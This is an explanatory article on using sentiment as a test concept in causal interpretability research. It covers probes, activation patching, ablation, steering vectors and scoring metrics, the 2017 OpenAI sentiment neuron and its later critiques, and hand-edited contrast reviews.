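# Sentiment as a Test Concept for Causal Interpretability

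## What the test is and why sentiment is used for it

Causal interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers change something inside the network and measure how the output changes. The field is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a network's internal states and weights as well as its answers. In much of the work on language models, a researcher claims that some internal quantity represents a concept, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the truth of a statement, and then has to show that the model's answers depend on that quantity.

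Sentiment, or valence, means how positive or negative a text or word is about its subject. Researchers have used it as a test concept for interpretability since at least 2017, when a group at OpenAI reported a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews. They are often more interested in the method than in sentiment itself. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) say in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that the long-term goal of their line of research is to detect deception, though they think it a bit naive to expect a single "deception direction". A method should work on something checkable before anyone trusts it to detect deception, and few properties of text are easier to check than whether a film review is positive or negative.

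### The vector at each token

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, at each token's position. The vector begins as an embedding, the entry for that token in a learned table. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. The state after layer $\ell$ is therefore a plain sum,

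$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads copy information from one position to another; the MLP works on each position separately. So the state above a word late in the sentence can hold information about words that came earlier, and whatever a layer has written stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

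The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that researchers have used for sentiment experiments, uses a vector with 896 entries. At the last position, the model converts the final state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The second conversion rescales all tokens alike, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A logit difference of 2.5 in favour of "great" means the model gives "great" about twelve times the probability of "terrible".

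A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) in this space. Projecting a state onto it means taking the dot product of the two, which gives a single number. For example, suppose a model's state has only two numbers, and its final state is (3, 1) after reading a review containing "great" and (-3, 2) when "terrible" replaces "great". If the direction is $d = (1, 0)$, the projections are 3 and -3, and a researcher who believes that $d$ carries sentiment would call them sentiment scores.

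In a real model, $d$ would almost never be a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so in theory no single coordinate is special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates are nevertheless somewhat special in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimisation algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately during training.

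The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is a hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. If a model stores more features than its state has dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so changing the state along one will also shift its projection onto others.

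### What a probe can and cannot show

The easiest way to look for sentiment in these vectors is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from internal states. A linear probe for two classes learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and predicts "positive" whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. If the probe is accurate on texts outside its training set, the states contain information from which a classifier can recover the label.

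A probe can accurately read information that the model does not use. In the invented model, the second coordinate is 1 after "great" and 2 after "terrible", so a probe that looks only at that coordinate, with its threshold at 1.5, sorts the two texts perfectly. The coordinate's effect on the answer depends on how later steps in the model use it. Suppose the model computes the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great" as the dot product of the final state with (-1, 0.5). The "great" text then scores -2.5 and the "terrible" text scores 4, and the second coordinate contributes 0.5 of the 6.5 gap between them. If its weight were 0, the probe would be just as accurate, but the coordinate would have no effect on the answer.

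This happens in trained networks too. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic data to control how a property related to the network's task. Probes with one or two layers and 10 to 1,000 units recovered the property well above chance, even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Shrinking the network's representation lowered probe accuracy but not accuracy on the main task, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

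A linear probe is too weak to work out anything complicated by itself, so some once hoped that its success would show that it was picking up features the network uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes this view alongside looser interpretations of a good score, such as the "quality" or "extractability" of a representation, and finds that the method supports some of these conclusions better than others. Barez and colleagues add two ordinary ways for a probe to go wrong. It may pick up something merely correlated with the label, as word frequency is with part of speech, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise. A standard check for fitting noise is to train the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's, but this does not test whether the network uses the feature.

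Some applications, such as a monitor that flags texts for a person to review, only require that a concept can be read reliably from the model, whether or not the model uses that concept. But a claim about how the model produces its answer has to be tested by intervening on the model.

### Changing the state

Activation patching means running a model on one input while replacing an internal state with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one key respect, runs the model on one of them (the source), and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt (the base), overwriting the state of interest with its saved value. If the output moves towards what the source prompt would have produced, that state carried something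 relevant to the difference between the prompts. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the effect lies.

The two prompts for sentiment form a contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the concept under test. Tigges and colleagues give the example of "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Both sentences are in English, are about a film, and have the same grammar and length, so copying a state from one run to the other doesn't change any of these features.

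What the swap does carry over is everything else that differs between "great" and "terrible", and they differ in more than sentiment: in spelling, in how common they are, in the phrases they tend to occur in. Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire state at a chosen layer and position, moves all of it at once. Directional patching replaces only the part of the state that lies along one direction:

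$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + d\,\bigl(d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\bigr).$$

The inner dot product gives the difference between the two states along $d$, and multiplying by $d$ turns that number back into a vector to add. The patched state has the source's projection onto $d$ and keeps the base's values in every perpendicular direction. The formula requires $d$ to have length one, since a vector of length two would move the state four times as far as it should.

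With the numbers above, the source minus the base is (-3, 2) - (3, 1) = (-6, 1). Its dot product with $d = (1, 0)$ is -6, so the patch adds (-6, 0) to the base and yields (-3, 1). The logit difference of that state is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the logit for "terrible" is now 3.5 higher than the logit for "great", whereas before the patch it was 2.5 lower. Patching in the full source state would have made it 4 higher. The table lists this patch and the other common interventions, all applied to the text with "great".

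| Intervention on the "great" text | Resulting state | Logit difference, "terrible" over "great" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | -2.5 | 0 |
| Whole-state patch | (-3, 2) | 4.0 | +6.5 |
| Directional patch along (1, 0) | (-3, 1) | 3.5 | +6.0 |
| Directional patch along (0, 1) | (3, 2) | -2.0 | +0.5 |
| Ablation of (1, 0), set to zero | (0, 1) | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Addition of -6 times (1, 0) | (-3, 1) | 3.5 | +6.0 |
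| Addition of -12 times (1, 0) | (-9, 1) | 9.5 | +12.0 |

The fourth row is the accurate but nearly idle probe from before, now put to a causal test.

The invented state is the last one before the answer, so copying all of it reproduces the source's logit difference exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds in general for the last layer's state at the last position, and also for all positions of one layer together, provided the two texts line up token by token. Copying a single position in the middle of the network may not reproduce the difference, because the answer also depends on the other positions. In the paper's running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processes two versions of a short film review that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching just one of those two words produces roughly half the shift that patching every position does. The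 later layers of a real network are also not linear, so we can't calculate the effect of a patch in the middle by multiplying by a fixed vector like (-1, 0.5), and have to run the rest of the model instead.

Ablation removes a component or direction, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what the model loses. In the invented model, setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the "great" text at 0.5 and the "terrible" text at 1.0. The gap between them shrinks from 6.5 to 0.5, and the model now answers "terrible" to both, so its accuracy drops to chance. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an internal state. They prefer patching to either because it usually keeps the model closer to states that real texts produce. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because when researchers disable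 one attention head, others sometimes take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one finding in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output after ablation does not prove that the model didn't use what the researcher removed.

Activation addition adds a vector to the state, usually while the model is generating text. The vector is called a steering vector when it is used to push the text towards a concept. In the table, adding -6 times the direction gives the same result as the directional patch, but only because -6 happens to be the distance between these two texts. Adding -12 times the direction gives a logit difference of 9.5, which neither text comes near. The researcher chooses how much to add, whereas the source text determines the size of a patch, so a large enough addition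 may put the model in a state that no text would cause. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of the technique for this reason and rely on their patching results to support its results.

The result of patching can depend on the direction of the swap. Copying a state into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether that state is sufficient to restore it, while copying a foreign state into a run that has the behaviour tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use small logic circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model outputs "terrible" only if both the adjective and the verb of a review are negative. Patching one negative word into a positive review would not change the output, so that word's position would look irrelevant. But patching a positive word into the same position in a negative review would change the output, making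 the position look decisive. Sentiment makes it easy to run both tests, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do for every pair, because both halves of a pair are ordinary reviews with a right answer and either can serve as the base.

### Two ways to score an intervention

A change of 6.0 in logit difference means little without something to compare it with. The usual remedy is a normalised score, which divides the change by the change that the full switch of input would bring:

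$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}} = \frac{3.5 - (-2.5)}{4 - (-2.5)} = \frac{6.0}{6.5} \approx 92\%,$$

where $z$ is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 100% that it moved the answer as far as the other text would have. Nothing keeps the score between those limits. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses the same kind of scale on a task about names, notes that values outside the range are possible, and the addition of -12 in the table would score 185%.

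Papers use different denominators to calculate percentages, so comparing percentages across papers can be very misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fraction by which a patch lowers the original logit difference. On that scale, the same directional patch lowers a logit difference of 2.5 in favor of "great" to -3.5, a drop of 240%. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) defines 100% as the effect of a reference patch that overwrites the last token's state after every remaining layer.

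The score also depends on how it is averaged. Barez and colleagues compute a score for each pair and average the scores, while Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the patch's average effect by the average full effect. The two results can differ widely if the model barely distinguishes the texts in even one pair. In the pair above, the patch moves the answer by 6.0 and the full switch by 6.5. If the patch moves the answer by 1.0 in a second pair and the full switch by only 0.5, the mean of the two ratios is 146%, but the ratio of the two means is 100%, because both effects total 7.0.

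The flip rate is a simpler measure. It is the share of pairs on which the intervention reverses the model's answer, which here means that the logit difference crosses zero. The directional patch in the example, from -2.5 to 3.5, counts as a flip. Papers also call the measure logit-flip accuracy or interchange accuracy. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how far the patch moves the logit difference. A patch that moves the example from -2.5 to -0.5 covers 31% of the distance from base to source but does not count as a flip. On another pair, with the base at -0.5 and the source at 6.0, a patch that reaches 0.5 covers only 15% and does count. For this kind of reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats the logit difference as the better measure of a patch's success.

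Probability is another possible metric, and it can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that, with the same patches, the last token of the subject looked more important when effects were measured in probability than in logit difference. A sentiment result is easier to trust when it comes with both a normalised logit difference and a flip rate, since the two fail in different ways.

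### Why sentiment

All of these procedures need pairs of texts with a known difference and a way to tell whether the model's answer changed. Sentiment makes both easy to get because it has two poles, and people seldom disagree about which one "wonderful" or "dreadful" belongs to, so the experimenter knows the correct answers. If a method fails to find sentiment in a model that classifies reviews well, the problem is more likely to be with the method than with the model.

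Sentence pairs with opposite sentiment are easy to make. Changing one word, such as "horrible" to "incredible", reverses the label and leaves the sentence grammatical. Tigges and colleagues built their first set of reviews from only a fixed sentence frame, 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. Any two adjectives also differ in ways unrelated to sentiment, so many pairs are better than one. Across dozens of adjectives, those other differences should mostly average out, leaving the difference in sentiment.

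The answer can also be a single word. If the prompt ends just before the verdict, the experimenter can compare the logits of "great" and "terrible" instead of judging a paragraph of generated text. Longer answers take more work to score. For example, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* adds up the log probabilities of every token in each complete answer, including the end marker.

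Sentiment is also useful because small models can already do the task, and an experiment can only explain a behaviour that the model has. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, completes the templated reviews correctly. Pythia-1.4b, an open research model about eleven times larger, correctly classified 83% of the review phrases that Tigges and colleagues tried on it, without any worked examples in the prompt. More complicated tasks can require larger models. When the same researchers wrote stories about two characters with opposite feelings about parties, the smallest model that could keep track of who felt what was Pythia-2.8b. Using a small model reduces the computation needed for patching, which takes a separate run for every place the researcher wants to test. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 240 places where one could replace the state for each pair of prompts.

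Finally, people have been publishing reviews with star ratings for decades, so researchers have more labelled text for sentiment than for most other concepts, including truth and deception.

Templated reviews are convenient, but the adjective alone reveals the reviewer's opinion, so a direction that only tracked pleasant and unpleasant words would pass the same tests as one that tracked the opinion. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results are evidence only about the kind of prompts used. Testing a claim about sentiment in ordinary prose therefore requires ordinary prose, with its negations, sarcasm and mixed opinions. Most studies use one of two collections of film reviews for this.

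### The two review collections

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher and colleagues published in 2013, contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, according to Tigges and colleagues. Unusually, people labelled every phrase within each sentence as well as the sentence itself. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot therefore has a positive label on one phrase, a negative label on another, and a separate label for the whole sentence. The original labels range from very negative to very positive, and researchers who want a two-way test merge them into two classes.

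Because SST has no ready-made contrast pairs, Tigges and colleagues created 460 pairs for patching by matching positive phrases with negative ones of the same number of tokens, hoping that the sentiment words would fall at similar positions. The matched phrases still differ in subject, vocabulary and structure as well as in sentiment. Whole-state patching transfers all of these differences, and even a directional patch copies a score from quite a different context. A lower result on SST than on templates may therefore reflect a worse direction, worse-matched pairs, or both.

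The IMDb collection, named after the film website, is larger and coarser. Maas and colleagues released it in 2011 with 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, each half evenly divided between positive and negative. The labels come from the reviewers' ratings out of ten. Four or lower counts as negative, seven or higher counts as positive, and the collection leaves out the reviews in between. Many reviews run to several paragraphs, but each has only one label. Most of a positive review can be a summary of a grim plot, so the words of a single sentence are a much poorer guide to the label than they are in SST.

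## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI used both of these collections for testing, but trained their language model on Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reports that they then found a single unit in the model, the sentiment neuron, whose value followed the sentiment of the text.

### A network that reads one byte at a time

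Their model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. A transformer keeps a vector for every token, but a recurrent network has just one state, which it updates at each step, so whatever it retains from the text so far has to fit in there. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) controls the updates with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. For each unit, meaning each entry of the state,

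$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(\hat{h}_t), \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the unit's memory after step $t$, $\hat{h}_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ is the value that the unit passes on, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the gates. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the unit holds its value over many characters. A unit that keeps track of a reviewer's mood would need to do this.

Radford and colleagues used a variant called the multiplicative LSTM. In an ordinary LSTM, the same weights carry the old state forward whatever the next character is. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, let the character rescale the old state first:

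$$m_t = (W_{mx}x_t) \odot (W_{mh}h_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current character, the $W$s are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network then uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ to compute the new input and the gates, so each character changes the state in its own way. Because $W_{mh}$ mixes all the entries of $h_{t-1}$, any unit's next value can depend on every other unit's current value.

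The OpenAI model had one layer of 4,096 units. It made a single pass through 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes, which took a month on four graphics processors. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. It reached 1.12 bits per byte, meaning it typically gave the correct byte a probability of about 46%.

### From a sparse classifier to one unit

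To classify a review, Radford and colleagues ran it through the model, took the 4,096 memory values at the end, squashed them to between -1 and 1, and trained a linear probe on the result. They added an L1 penalty, so training minimised

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot s_i + b)}\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $s_i$ is the squashed state for review $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and -1 for a negative one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum charges the classifier for every bit of weight it uses. A unit that doesn't improve the predictions enough to pay for its weight gets a weight of exactly zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, recounts that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that looking into this led the researchers to the one that mattered most.

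On IMDb, a histogram of this unit's final values has two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, or 145 more of the 25,000 reviews. On SST, a classifier using all the units reached 91.8%, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. With only 11 labelled examples, it matched an earlier network trained on all 6,920 sentences in the training set.

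The unit's value also changes as the model reads. OpenAI displayed it character by character, and it moved sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own.

Other training runs produced similar results. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), adds a second model trained with nearly the same settings, whose best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDb. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained the network at NVIDIA in about three days. Using the full set of units, they got 90.8% on SST and 92.5% on IMDb.

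All of this evidence is correlational, since it comes from reading the unit without changing it. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows only that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has this one, though Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that one number holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The other units could contain much the same information, spread across many of them, and an L1 penalty would hide this because it discourages putting weight on redundant units.

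*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* leaves open why sentiment ends up in one unit. The paper suggests that sentiment helps to predict what comes next in a review, which would explain why the model learns it. It points to the gates as a possible reason sentiment is concentrated in one unit, since they act on each unit separately and so may favour storing a concept along a single coordinate.

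### Reviews written with the unit held fixed

The causal evidence comes from generated text. The model generates one byte at a time, and each byte becomes input for the next step. Radford and colleagues generated text with the sentiment unit fixed at 1 or at -1 for every step. They printed ten random samples, five for each setting, but reported no human or classifier scores for them and printed no samples from the unmodified model for comparison.

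The samples mostly read as intended. One positive sample begins "Best hammock ever!" and one negative sample calls the purchase "A waste of time and money." However, another of the five negative samples opens with "Great little item" and never becomes clearly negative. The researchers acknowledge that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and suggest this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. A model trained on such data would probably write mostly positive reviews anyway, so the positive samples are weak evidence and the argument depends mostly on the five negative ones.

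Fixing the unit at 1 or -1 is also extreme. By the LSTM equations, $h_t$ is a value between -1 and 1 multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, so it can approach 1 or -1 but never reach either. In a real review, the value also moves up and down with the text. OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the published samples cover only these two values.

Two years later, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They used a 4,096-unit network based on NVIDIA's code, gave it 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had it write 20 new reviews from each. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, checked whether the sentiment matched the original. On Amazon, fixing the sentiment neuron raised the share of matches from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp, the share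 went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

Even with the neuron fixed, about three reviews in ten came out with the wrong sentiment. The effect is much weaker than the ten printed samples suggest, but unlike the original experiment, this one did not use OpenAI's network, and the real review at the start already pushed the text towards the same sentiment as the neuron, which left less for the neuron to change. A harder test would be to set the neuron to negative after a positive review and count how often the new text turned negative.

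### Classifying reviews without the unit

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all of the sentiment information. They ran labelled reviews through the model using OpenAI's released weights, then trained the same kind of classifier on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDb, they used MR, a set of short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and CR, a set of customer reviews of products. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

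| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowers the score by at most 0.66 points. The other units therefore hold nearly everything a classifier needs, which contradicts OpenAI's interpretation of its own small gap. The neuron by itself does remarkably well for a single number, but it falls about 3 points behind the full set of units on the three collections of short reviews, and only 0.8 behind on IMDb, where OpenAI made its comparison.

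Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score lay in the lower tail of the distribution. This confirms that sentiment information is spread widely through the state. The neuron is still unusual, because it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match its score.

There is very little evidence for their further suggestion that the neuron can hurt performance. Removing it raises the SST score by 0.11 points, or about two sentences when a fifth of the collection is held out for testing. They also removed each of the 4,096 units in turn, and the best result was 92.15%, about eight more sentences correct than with all the units in place. The best of 4,096 attempts could easily be that much better by chance.

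Another of their experiments tested what the final state represents by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. Accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference on the much longer IMDb reviews, but ten extra words reduced accuracy to between 50% and 54%. When the classifier used the average state over the whole review, its accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word added. A negative review that ends in "Wonderful" is arguably a different text, so not all of the drop counts as error. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The tone of the last few words may be more useful for predicting the next byte than the reviewer's overall verdict.

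Donnelly and Roegiest urge caution for two reasons. A classifier that relies on one understandable neuron may be biased by it and ignore useful information elsewhere. A classifier that relies on the final state is also easy to fool.

### Driving an output and being needed for it

OpenAI overwrote the unit inside the running language model. Donnelly and Roegiest let the language model run as usual, deleted the unit's value from the list of numbers it produced, and retrained a classifier on the rest. Their result shows that a classifier doesn't need the unit's value, but not that the language model could do without the unit. The unit was still active while the model read the review and could influence all the others at every step, so some of the sentiment information in the remaining 4,095 units may have come from it.

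Changing a unit's value can flip a model's answer even when the model would answer correctly without that unit. Suppose a model has two units, $u$ and $v$, both equal to 1 in a positive review and -1 in a negative one, and favours "great" over "terrible" by $3u + 2v$. A positive review scores 5. Setting $u$ to -1 lowers the score to -1, which flips the answer. Setting $u$ to 0 lowers it only to 2, so the answer is still right. Negative reviews behave the same way, with the signs reversed. A researcher who only counted correct answers would miss that deleting $u$ shrinks the margin from 5 to 2.

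A component can also be necessary for a sentiment judgment without determining whether that judgment is positive or negative. For example, if the score were $g \cdot v$, with $g$ a gate between 0 and 1, setting $g$ to 0 would leave the model with no answer, but no setting of $g$ could turn a positive answer into a negative one.

To find out whether the language model needed its sentiment neuron, someone would have to ablate it while the model runs, then measure how much worse the model predicts reviews and whether its continuations still match the reviews' sentiment. Neither paper reports this experiment. Similar tests on other networks have had mixed results. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, mention the sentiment neuron as an example of the selective units that attract researchers' attention. They silenced units inside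 image classifiers and found that how sharply a unit distinguished between classes was a poor predictor of how much the network lost without it. The correlation was 0.095 in one small network and negative in a larger one. But *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports LSTM language models that depend heavily on a few units. In 20 Italian models with 1,300 units each, removing the three most important units reduced average accuracy on the harder cases of a grammatical agreement task to 56% or lower, close to chance. If removing the sentiment neuron had little effect, redundancy could again be the reason, a problem that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises for single units.

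Researchers still have to draw this distinction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) pushes the states of current models along emotion and sentiment directions, and notes that the resulting changes show that the output is sensitive to those directions, not that the model normally relies on them. By then, the field had largely moved from single units to directions, which can combine many units. Tigges and colleagues could test whether a transformer needs its sentiment direction by removing that direction while the model runs.

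## Reviews rewritten by hand to change their sentiment

The classifier that led OpenAI to the sentiment neuron learned from positive reviews and unrelated negative ones. Any other difference between the two groups, such as the kinds of film people complain about, could have influenced the result. Contrast pairs should prevent this, but how well they work depends on where the second text in each pair comes from.

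### Four ways to get an opposite review

A researcher might want a negative counterpart to a positive review, such as this invented one: "The jokes are old, but the cast is wonderful and I was never bored." The researcher can ask a person to edit it, ask a language model to rewrite it, or pair it with an existing negative review. The other option is to fill in a template instead of using natural reviews.

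| Method | Negative text | What stays fixed | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "The film was dreadful." (positive version: "The film was wonderful.") | Every word but one | Spelling and frequency of the adjective |
| Human edit | "The jokes are old, the cast is dreadful and I was bored." | Topic and most of the words | Two words shorter, no "but", no negation |
| Pairing with an existing review | "Two hours of submarines. 3/10." | Nothing except the task of reviewing a film | Topic, length, vocabulary, format, a numerical rating |
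| Rewriting by a language model | "Unfortunately, the humour feels dated, the cast is uninspired, and the film ultimately fails to engage." | Topic and order of the points | Most of the words, the tone, the missing "I" |

A template gives the most control but, as with the templated reviews of Tigges and colleagues, it cannot separate the opinion from the adjective.

The human edit does better here because "bored" occurs in both versions but counts in the film's favour in one and against it in the other. A method that only adds up pleasant and unpleasant words would get that part wrong. However, the edit also removes a negation, and drops "but" because the old jokes no longer contrast with the rest. If editors do this often, the frequency of negation and contrast words will differ systematically between the two halves of the pairs.

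Pairing existing reviews takes little work and gives realistic text, but it controls only for what the researcher matches on, which was the number of tokens for the SST phrases in the first section. A language model that rewrites reviews keeps the reviewer's points but may also reword the parts that express no opinion. If the model often writes "ultimately", that word will appear in the rewritten version in many pairs.

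### Differences that more pairs do not remove

Averaging over many pairs removes a difference only if it is as likely to go one way as the other. Suppose that a model's state contains $s$ for a positive review and $-s$ for a negative one, and that reviews of horror films add another vector, $q$. If 10% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones are about horror films, the difference of means is

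$$(s + 0.1q) - (-s + 0.3q) = 2s - 0.2q.$$

More reviews make this estimate more precise but don't remove the $-0.2q$ term. A researcher who used the result as a sentiment direction would probably score reviews of horror films too low, even when the reviewer loved the film. In edited pairs, both reviews are about the same film, so $q$ cancels.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) treat the writing of contrasts as a central problem in *AutoLexSteer*. They point out that the two contrasting sets often differ in several ways at once, including length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing. A direction computed from such sets may encode one of these differences instead of the concept.

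Their own contrasts are between words rather than sentiments, and they use them to build steering vectors. To push a model from "treasury" towards "bank", they write prompts that ask it to guess a word from one of two lists of clues. Both lists include clues that suit either word, such as "money" and "finance", to keep the topic constant. The list for "bank" adds clues like "teller", and the list for "treasury" adds clues like "bonds".

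GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and Wang and colleagues discarded about three quarters of them. They dropped a pair of lists if the two differed in length by more than two tokens, if a clue gave away the answer, or if a clue was as vague as "thing". They also required a linear probe on the model's states to tell the two lists apart reasonably well. The probe check cannot replace the others, because a probe could also separate the lists by their length.

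### What crowd workers changed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit IMDb reviews. They left out the longest fifth of the collection, sampled 2,500 of the remaining reviews, half of them positive, and sent each to two workers. The workers had to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. They earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in the pilot studies.

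The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. The researchers kept one revision for each of the other 2,440, choosing at random if there were two. They split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Many of the workers replaced or inserted adjectives. Some put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, or turned a fact into a hope, so that a world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Some changed the rating in the text, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A model that can read numbers can get the label from the edited rating alone, so such a pair is a poor test of whether the model understands the rest of the review.

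Two workers rarely made the same edits to a review. On average, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and a contrast pair shows the one that a single editor chose.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on the originals, on the edits, or on both. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier whose only input is how often each word appears in a review. The LSTM processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards. BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text.

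| Training reviews | SVM: originals | SVM: edits | LSTM: originals | LSTM: edits | BERT: originals | BERT: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| About 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

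The SVM trained on the original reviews does no better than chance on the edited ones. Its score for a review is roughly a sum of word weights, so we can split it into a part $E$ from the words that the editor changed and a part $U$ from the rest. Suppose a positive review has $E = 1$ and $U = 2$, and the edit changes $E$ to $-1$. The score falls from 3 to 1, so the classifier still labels the review positive, because $U$, which helped it classify the original correctly, outweighs the new $E$.

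Many of the words in $U$ should not matter. The linear classifiers had learned to treat "romantic" and "both" as signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so each occurs about equally often with both labels in the combined data, and classifiers trained on that data did not rely on them. Adding more original reviews helped much less. An SVM trained on 19,000 of them still classified only 60.9% of the edited reviews correctly.

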